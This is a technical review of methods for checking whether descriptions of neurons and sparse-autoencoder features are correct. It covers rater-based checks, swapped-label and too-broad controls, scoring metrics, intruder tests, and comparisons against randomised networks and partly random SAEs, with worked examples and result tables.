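Researchers usually check a description of a neuron or feature by asking raters whether it fits the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. This check can't detect that a description is too broad, as the "pet" neuron example showed, and it can also miss that one is too narrow. Suppose a feature activates on 100 of 10,000 passages. It activates strongly on 20 passages from contracts that use the word "shall", and half as strongly on 80 passages from recipes, manuals and the rules of games that use "must". Raters see only the 20 contract passages. The table compares three descriptions they might be asked about. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of passages that both fit the description and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The correlation is between whether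 a passage fits the description and how strongly it activates the feature.

| Description | Passages it fits | Fits the top 20 | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 500 | 100% | 20% | 4% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "'Shall' in contracts" | 20 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| "Words that impose a duty" | 125 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Careful raters would approve all three descriptions. They would miss that "legal text" is far too broad because they never see the 480 legal passages that don't activate the feature, and that "'shall' in contracts" is too narrow because they never see the weaker activations. How much this narrowness matters depends on how strong the weaker activations are. If they were a fifth as strong as the others instead of half, "'shall' in contracts" would have a higher correlation than "words that impose a duty"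 (0.93 against 0.67).

Some studies show raters more than the top inputs. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and had people judge image regions from a single range. They asked separate questions about alignment, precision and relevance. A concept counted as aligned if it appeared in at least some of the regions. Broad concepts easily meet that standard, so detecting them depended on the precision question, which asked whether the concept was as specific as what the regions showed.

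### Ratings without a wrong description

Two studies of SAE features asked people whether they could find any description that fits. One of them, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), compared features from a gated SAE with features from an ordinary one. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from. For each feature, they tried to explain its behaviour, especially on the examples that activated it most strongly, and wrote down any explanation they found. They then chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for whether the feature was interpretable.

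With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% interval 0 to 0.26, one-sided *p* = 0.060). The researchers concluded that gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones. Each rater judged equal numbers of both kinds from the same places in the model, so a generous rater raised both averages and gave neither SAE an advantage. This design works well for a comparison, especially since there were some signs that raters judged differently. But if raters had said yes to nearly everything, a real difference between the SAEs would have been hard to see.

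*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each unit, they saw the words that activated it most, the words whose probability changed most when it was switched off, and passages with the activations marked in blue. They wrote a description and rated the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100.

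| Units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for making verbs agree with subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for guessing a person's profession | 36.0 | 81.5 |

SAE features scored higher in every row, and the gap was largest for the features that mattered most to the profession task. This is fairly convincing evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons. But neither study shows how raters would have scored a wrong description. A score of 52.8 could be impressive if meaningless collections of passages get 10, but it would mean little if they get 45.

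Raters in both studies also judged descriptions they had just thought of themselves, so they had little reason to doubt them. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often mistakenly labelled a feature by its subject matter ("text about politics") and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. These labels are nearly right, and a rater who has just written one may well rate the feature as highly interpretable. A simple check would be to mix passages from many features, present them as one feature, and count how often raters still find an explanation. SAEs trained on randomised networks offer a related check.

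### Pictures generated from random descriptions

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, measured how wrong descriptions score, although without human raters. Their method starts with the description instead of the most activating images. An image generator produces pictures of what the description names, such as a coffee mug. The researchers run these pictures through the network and compare the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. They use two scores. The first, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The second is the difference between the two average activations, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

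The test of the method used 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers. The correct description of an output neuron is known because it is the name of the class the neuron represents. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen class names. The average difference in activation was 6.5 to 13.1 standard deviations for correct names and close to zero for random ones.

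The method can therefore distinguish "coffee mug" from an unrelated class, but this is an easy test that doesn't show how "cup" or "kitchenware" would score. AUCs for random names had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, and more than one in ten were probably above 0.7, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single neuron is weak evidence that its description is right.

Kopf and colleagues then tested three ways of describing neurons inside six networks, where nobody knows the right answer:

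- INVERT, which chooses from the labels of a dataset, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96.
- CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images with text to choose from a list of common English words and dataset labels, had averages between 0.78 and 0.95.
- MILAN, a small network trained to describe a neuron's most activating images, had averages between 0.44 and 0.65.

On some of these networks, a published method did no better than random class names did in the earlier test. The image generator may be partly responsible, because MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a picture. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses the labels that maximise AUC.

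A description that is too narrow can also score well. Generated pictures of tabby cats would activate the "pet" neuron about as strongly as pictures of pets in general. The description "animal" would score lower, because pictures of bears and flamingos would not activate the neuron.

### Removing and adding labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring metrics by simulating descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They started with a correct description and a list of all the inputs it fits. In the missing-labels test, they removed each input from the list with a probability of one half to simulate a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, to simulate one that is too broad. A sensible metric should give a lower score in both cases.

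The study tested 18 metrics on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale for over 90% of units in every version of both tests.

| Result | Metrics | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall), AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | Missing and extra inputs both lower the score, even for rare concepts |
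| Failed with missing labels | Precision, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy, difference in mean activation | The inputs that remain on the list still activate the unit |
| Failed with extra labels | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on a sample of top and random inputs | The extra inputs hardly enter the score |
| Failed both | Accuracy, rank correlation (with either kind of sampling) | Inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description dominate the score |
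| Unclear | Inverse AUPRC, WPMI (a score from information theory) | The result depended on the settings |

An "inverse" metric measures how well the activation picks out inputs that fit the description. Both scores in *CoSy* failed the missing-labels test. Recall, which raters measure when they see only the top inputs, failed the extra-labels test on every unit.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose five of 10,000 inputs activate a feature, and a description fits exactly those five. If a broader description also fits five other inputs, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.95%. This is a serious problem for SAE features, which activate rarely by design.

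A metric that would otherwise work can fail because of how its test inputs are sampled. Automated interpretability scores often use a mix of strongly activating and random inputs, which Oikarinen and colleagues reproduced with 25 of each. If a broad description wrongly fits one input in a thousand, the 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including one that it wrongly fits. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found high error rates in GPT-4's neuron descriptions, even though those descriptions had scored well on such samples.

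One objection to the extra-labels test is that real descriptions don't go wrong by including random inputs. The researchers therefore repeated the test with real broader categories and got almost identical results.

They also ran an experiment that resembles a swapped-label control. They took units with a known function, scored each one against its correct description and many incorrect ones, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation was the best scoring method at 0.88. Recall got 0.67, so judging a description only by the top inputs is much better than guessing when the incorrect descriptions are mostly about something else, even though it cannot detect that a description is too broad.

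The labels in all of these tests came from datasets or models, so the tests evaluate the metrics but don't show how well people would apply them.

### Asking people only what they see

People can provide the labels without judging whether an explanation is good. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues gave crowd workers a neuron's description and 15 photographs, and asked them to select the photographs that contained the described concept. The researchers then estimated how well these answers correlated with the neuron's activations across a whole dataset.

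Generosity has little effect on this measure. Someone who selects every photograph, or selects at random, doesn't show which ones activate the neuron, so their selections don't raise the description's score.

Having three people label every photograph for one description would cost about $600, so the researchers first reduced the number of photographs. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text, to find the ones likely to matter most for the correlation, mainly those that strongly activated the neuron and seemed to contain the concept. They showed workers these photographs more often and gave each one less weight in the calculation to compensate. This reduced the cost about thirtyfold compared with choosing photographs at random.

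They then used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers. In the earlier lizard example, with lizards in 1% of photographs and an error rate of 13%, most reports from a single worker were false. If two workers both report a lizard, the probability that there is one is

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

If SigLIP had already estimated the probability at 50%, the same two answers would raise it to 98%. Starting from SigLIP's estimates reduced the cost by another factor of about five. Each description then needed two workers and 90 photographs, which cost 72 cents. The full study of 1,000 descriptions cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without these savings.

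The formula assumes that workers are as likely to miss a lizard that is in the photograph as to report one that isn't. If they lean towards saying yes, the formula will give too much weight to their positive answers. Using separate error rates for photographs with and without the concept would fix this.

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The first two columns of results use only the workers' answers, with the same starting probability for every photograph. The last column averages these results with those that also used SigLIP's estimates.

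| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Oikarinen and colleagues describe Linear Explanations as clearly the best. It came first on both networks, but with the workers' answers alone, its lead over the runner-up was only 0.02 to 0.03, and the standard errors of the individual scores were 0.011 to 0.018. Including SigLIP's estimates increased the lead, but the version of Linear Explanations in this study also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so those estimates may have favored it. Two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect.

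MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers suspect that these two methods focus on the most activating images, so their descriptions are too specific. The methods used GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, so the result may not hold for current models.

All of the correlations are low. Even a correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. This is partly because workers made mistakes and partly because each description was limited to one concept, while many neurons respond to several. But a description may fit a neuron's top images well and still predict very little about the neuron overall.

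### A chance level from mismatched pairs

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, had people write descriptions and used a model to score them. They trained SAEs on six image models and showed people the nine images that most strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. People described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to measure how similar each description was to the most active patches of the nine images.

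These similarity scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 and are hard to interpret without a baseline. For comparison, the researchers calculated the average similarity between descriptions and images from different features, which was 0.19. This is a swapped-label control with a model as the rater.

Subtracting the baseline of 0.19 makes the relative difference between models larger. The median score was 0.274 for the best model and 0.253 for the worst, which is about 8% lower. After subtraction, the scores are 0.084 and 0.063, and the worst model is 25% lower. However, mismatched pairs are an easy baseline to beat when most features concern different things, and the test uses only the strongest activations, so a description that is too broad could still score well above 0.19.

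People's confidence was a poor guide to these scores. They were most confident about features from DINOv2 (3.68 on average), but its descriptions had the second-lowest median similarity, and people agreed less about how to describe the same feature than they did for any other model. The differences in confidence were small and there were only six models, but this is still a reason to be careful with studies that ask people how interpretable a feature seems, such as the one by Marks and colleagues.

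### Evaluation without written descriptions

A feature may have a recognisable pattern that is hard to put into words. To test for this, some researchers leave out the description and ask people to predict which inputs activate a unit. In an established version for image models, people see some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely do, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly.

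This is a forced choice, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, but Colin and colleagues found that people could do better than chance without useful examples. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should give almost no information about what activates it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the barely activating images helped them rule out one of the options. If those images all show corn, for example, a new picture of corn is unlikely to be the answer.

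An earlier study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above, so their order reverses. When researchers say that people can interpret a unit, they don't usually mean that people know what it ignores, though this is arguably part of understanding it. The size of the advantage from knowing what a unit ignores also depends on the network.

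Colin and colleagues avoided the problem in their own study by asking people to click where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the six models had median scores between 71 and 86. Models that did well on this test also tended to do well on the written descriptions.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an intruder test for text. Each question has five short passages, four that activate a feature to a similar degree and one, the intruder, that doesn't activate it at all. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. They took the test themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, they recognised it about 56% of the time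 overall. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Language models ranked the features in much the same order as people did. The rank correlation between the human scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, was 0.85. In a smaller test with 40 features, the correlation between two people was 0.87. Weaker models agreed less with people, and a low-compute method based on the similarity of passages agreed much less, at 0.48. People usually scored higher than the models, so the models were probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice.

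Agreement of this kind shows that people and models find the same features easy, but both may be relying on the same superficial clue. The intruders were passages that activated other features, so they would often have been about a different topic. For example, a recipe stands out among four contracts even to someone who wrongly thinks that a feature for words of duty responds to legal text in general. A fifth contract that does not activate the feature would be a harder test.

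The intruder test also provides evidence that weak activations often follow a pattern, which can differ from the pattern in the top examples. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy stayed well above chance with the weakest activations, and above 75% for the most interpretable features. In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so to a different degree. A language model identified a very weak one among four very strong ones 51% of the time. These results weaken what would otherwise be a good reason to show raters only the top examples, which is that activations near zero are often very noisy, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention.

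### A swapped-label control, step by step

Suppose a team has descriptions of 200 SAE features from a language model and wants to estimate how many are right. The same procedure would work for NLA descriptions of whole internal states, with some changes to the evidence raters see.

1. **Choose the features and passages.** Draw the 200 features at random, and rate them on passages that the author of the descriptions hasn't seen.

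2. **Make two sets of wrong descriptions.** For the first, put the features in random order and give each one the description of the next, with the last getting the description of the first. For the second, give each feature the description of another feature with a similar meaning, so that "words that impose a duty" might become "words that grant permission". Leave out pairs of features that activate on mostly the same passages, because the swapped description could be correct. Keep vague descriptions such as "formal English". If raters approve them for one feature after another, that is worth knowing.

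3. **Prepare the evidence.** For each description, show four passages that strongly activate the feature, four that weakly activate it, and four that leave it silent but fit the description as closely as possible. Label each group.

4. **Assign the descriptions.** Divide the raters into three groups. Everyone sees each feature once, with its own description, a random swap or a similar swap, and the groups rotate so that every version gets a rating. Don't tell raters how many descriptions are wrong.

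5. **Include some descriptions known to be correct.** These could be for features that activate on a single word and nothing else, which a computer can verify. They provide an estimate of TA, though probably a high one, because such features are easy to judge.

6. **Calculate the share that is correct.** Use only approval rates from this experiment. Raters who come across many wrong descriptions may become stricter, so their false-acceptance rate may not apply to an earlier study in which nearly every description looked reasonable.

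In a hypothetical study, raters approve 76% of the features' own descriptions, 15% of random swaps, 45% of similar swaps and 90% of descriptions known to be correct. Using random swaps to measure FA gives an estimated share correct of 0.61 / 0.75, or 81%. Using similar swaps gives 0.31 / 0.45, or 69%. If the team has no descriptions known to be correct, it can set TA to 1, which gives the lowest share compatible with the other rates, or 56% with similar swaps.

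With one rating for each version of each feature, the 95% interval around the 69% runs from about 55% to 83%, even if the 90% figure is exact. Rating more features would narrow the interval. Oikarinen and colleagues paid six cents for a screen of 15 photographs. At that price per rating, the 600 ratings of real and swapped descriptions would cost $36, though text should cost more because it takes longer to read.

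Swapping can still miss a common error, descriptions that are too broad, because another feature's description is rarely just a broader version of the right one. The team can test for this by adding a fourth version that broadens the correct description, for example from "words that impose a duty" to "legal or instructional text". They should first check that the broader description fits many passages that do not activate the feature.

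## Running the same method on a randomised network

Raters who reject random and swapped descriptions can evidently tell when a description doesn't match a neuron. But a matching description may reveal nothing about what the network has learned, because a neuron with random weights can also respond to a pattern in its input. Researchers therefore also run the same method on a randomised network, a copy of the original with random weights. If the copy's explanations look just as convincing, convincing explanations are not evidence that the original network has learned anything.

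### Heatmaps from random image classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test for heatmaps. They took a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and drew the heatmap for the same picture again. They then randomised the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights remained. In another version, they randomised a single layer each time and kept the learned weights in the others. A classifier with random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that shows what mattered to the trained classifier should change a great deal.

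They also used a shuffled-training-label control, in which they assigned labels to the training pictures at random and trained a new classifier until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the pictures. The classifier could only memorise these labels, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Unlike the swapped-label control, this control changes the network itself, and it tests whether a heatmap depends on the real relationship between pictures and labels. If a classifier trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps of CT scans, the heatmaps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

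| Method | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
| GradCAM | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Heatmap stays the same | Heatmap changes, but still covers plausible parts of the picture |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

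Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM heatmap by one from guided backpropagation, also stayed the same when the weights were random.

An object can stay visible in the heatmap even when the network is random. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies each pixel's value by how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Suppose a picture has four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black background. If the trained network's sensitivities are 0.5, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.7, the heatmap is 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.7. If a random network's are −0.4, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, the heatmap is 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.5. The bright pixel that counts for the answer in one network counts against it in the other. But a heatmap that shows only the size of each number highlights the same two pixels for both networks, because the background pixels are always zero.

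Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real heatmaps. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, when they kept the signs of the values, the correlation between heatmaps from the original and randomised networks fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the heatmaps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it moves back through the network, and earlier theoretical work had found that it partly reconstructs the picture. Its heatmaps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a neural network.

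People's ratings would probably not have exposed the problem. Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction between GradCAM, which passes this test, and guided backpropagation, which fails it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task and the pictures. When a picture contains only one object, even a random network's heatmap may fall on it. The researchers put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one classifier to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object the classifier had to name, and the random network's heatmaps looked different. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned if the picture also contains an object the network must ignore. That doesn't help someone looking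 at a guided backpropagation heatmap of a single bird, because a random network would have produced the same one.

### Features of random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models, whose weights from before training are also public, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several versions of each model and trained separate SAEs on each version.

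The versions differ in how they treat embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the network's input.

| Version of the model | What is random | Does a token always get the same embedding? | Interpretability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes | Standard for comparison |
| Before training | All weights | Yes | Close to the trained model's |
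| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Yes | Close to the trained model's |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights between the input and output embeddings | Yes | Close to the trained model's |
| Noise input | The embedding, drawn afresh each time a token occurs | No | Near chance |

Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature based on the passages that activated it most. The same model then used the description to classify whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the AUC for telling correctly marked passages from incorrectly marked ones, so random guessing gets 0.5.

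In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. They were also similar when the judge picked out whole passages instead of marked tokens, and when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. The scores were not very sensitive to the quality of the SAE. In the 1-billion-parameter model, much smaller SAEs reconstructed the network's activity noticeably worse but had similar interpretability scores.

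Acquiescence can't explain these results, because a judge that said yes to every example would score 0.5, the same as chance. The near-chance scores with noise input also show that the judge could not use a description to score well when the feature had no consistent pattern. The features of random networks must therefore have had patterns that the descriptions captured at least roughly.

The paper gives examples of these patterns. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature's strongest activations were all on the token "papers", and its description was about that word. In a re-randomised version, another feature's strongest activations were all on "small", and its description was "adjectives describing size", along with the nouns they describe. A third feature activated on "Stark" in passages about the superhero Tony Stark, Starkville and a lighting company called Stark Raving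 Solutions. The describing model's explanation was that the feature responded to people or entities with authority over something.

The first description is right, the second is too broad and the third is wrong. As with the "pet" neuron, a broad description can still get a good score. A judge given "adjectives describing size" would pick out "small" from a list of random words, but the description would score worse if the judge also had to reject "large" and "tiny".

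### Measures that do separate trained and random networks

Trained and random networks do not always score similarly. Heap and colleagues found that the randomised versions of small models scored relatively low, while the gap between trained and randomised versions was narrower in larger models. In an earlier study, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one.

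The size of the SAEs may be part of the reason. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, or about 33,000 in the smallest model and 262,000 in the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so only the SAEs for larger models had room for a separate feature for every token. A feature that activates on one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues similarly suspect that features become more specific in larger SAEs, which makes the judge's task easier.

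Results also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They argue that language is unusual because many concepts appear rarely and have words of their own. A chess concept such as a knight fork has no symbol of its own in the record of a game, so a random network can't simply copy it from the input.

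Even when average scores are similar, another measure can separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

where *qᵢ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i*. A feature that activates only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits. One that activates equally on "shall", "must", "required" and "obliged" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more general concepts. In random models it stayed lower.

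Entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. Noise input produced the highest entropy, because its features activated on unrelated tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version stood out for having features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. These features activated on many different tokens, and a description could still predict where they would activate. In the random versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. This is good evidence that the trained model had learned something the random ones lacked, a difference hidden by averaging the interpretability scores.

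Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of the trained model and on the same layer of the model before training. Interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. These SAEs had too few features to give every token its own, so spare capacity for single-token features can't fully explain the similar scores.

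Tests based on labelled concepts gave a clearer result. In sparse probing, researchers look for the one or few features that best predict a label, such as the profession of the person in a biography. In spurious correlation removal, they start with a classifier that uses gender as a cue for profession, and test whether removing a few features corrects it. SAEs from the trained model did much better on both tests than SAEs from the random model, which did about as well as reading individual values of the network's internal state without an SAE, or worse.

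But the random network still contained information about the labels. When Karvonen and colleagues let a classifier use the network's whole internal state, it predicted the labels with 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. These figures are for the networks, not the SAEs. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the random network scored about 34 points above chance, compared with 44 for the trained one. A classifier can recognise a nurse's biography from words such as "patients" and "ward" even if the network has learned nothing about nursing.

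SAEs from the random model scored higher on one test, targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing the features for one concept damages only the classifier for that concept. But Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across models, since the random model's classifiers were much less accurate to begin with. They had designed their tests to compare different SAEs on the same network.

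Researchers can also test whether a measure gives lower scores for an untrained SAE than for a trained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) did this with labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Its new scores, which match features to labelled concepts, fell sharply when the researchers used an untrained SAE or replaced the network's activity with random numbers. An existing similarity measure called CKNNA also fell with random activity, but it was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, so a high CKNNA score can't establish that a trained SAE has found anything.

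### Random parts in an SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on trained language models but fixed part of each SAE at random values. An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each feature activates. Its decoder has one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the network's state.

They tested three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The third froze the encoder's random directions, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

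In the paper's main comparison, these versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In causal editing, researchers change some features to try to alter one fact, for instance so that the model places Paris in Japan, while leaving other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris.

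No single version achieved all three results. The table gives the scores for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activity that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
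| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the SAE with the fixed decoder, which did badly on editing, while the 0.73 on editing comes from the one whose decoder could move. With a limit of 0.8, a direction can still change considerably in training, because a direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a new one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction restricted in this way has almost no chance of lining up with any given true feature. But a direction can carry useful information without lining up exactly.

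Which half of the SAE is random matters more for feature descriptions, because a description predicts when a feature activates, and the encoder determines that. Both versions with a restricted decoder could still learn when their features should activate, so it is not very surprising that the one with the movable decoder scored 0.88 in the detailed results, nearly the same as a fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gets 0.5, so some random activation patterns are easy to describe, but far from all of them.

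The claim that the restricted versions "match" trained SAEs is also too strong. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across three layers in two language models, with three training runs for each SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Some of the ties on editing mean little, because the score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the restricted ones between 0.49 and 0.51, so none of them was doing much editing there.

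The remaining results are still a problem for the usual tests. On probing, the SAE with a fixed random decoder scored 0.19 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

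Their other experiment used artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the true directions each one found.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows exactly the same number of active features for every data point, recovered 43%. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations in the distribution the researchers used, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well even if it recovers almost only those features.

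When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Another type of SAE, BatchTopK, found only three out of 3,200, although its explained variance was about 0.67. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well while missing nearly all of the true features. The percentages don't estimate how many features SAEs miss in language models, because these data leave out the correlations between features in real networks, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

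### A test against many random networks

A single random network gives only one score, and another might score higher or lower by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

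The proposed test has four steps. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and calculate a score, *T*. They make *B* randomised networks, apply the whole method to each one and calculate its score in the same way. They count how many of the random scores are at least as high as *T*, and call this number *k*. The *p*-value is then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

The added ones count the trained network as one of the draws, which stops *p* from ever being zero.

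Suppose the descriptions of a trained network's features score 0.82 on average, and the researchers repeat the method on 20 random networks. If none reaches 0.82, *p* = 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 networks. If one does, *p* = 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, up to four could reach 0.82 and *p* would still be below 0.05.

A low *p*-value doesn't mean that most of the score comes from learning. If all 20 random networks scored between 0.80 and 0.81, *p* would again be 0.048, but readers would learn more from knowing that random networks came within two points of the trained one. Researchers should therefore also report the difference in scores.

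The paper applies the test to linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal state. Each experiment used 100 random networks.

- For whether a film review is positive, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the same layer in random networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and the advantage was much smaller than the advantage over guessing.
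- For the locations of places around the world, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the embeddings of Pythia's 160-million-parameter version. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was clearly significant.

In the first two cases, a comparison with guessing would have made BERT's layers appear to add information that was already in the words. The place names show that the test can also find evidence of learning. There, the researchers kept the learned embeddings and randomised only the layers after them, so the test measured what those layers had added. If they had randomised the embeddings too, it would have measured what the whole network had learned. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers or use a partly trained network, and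 they need to report which option they chose.

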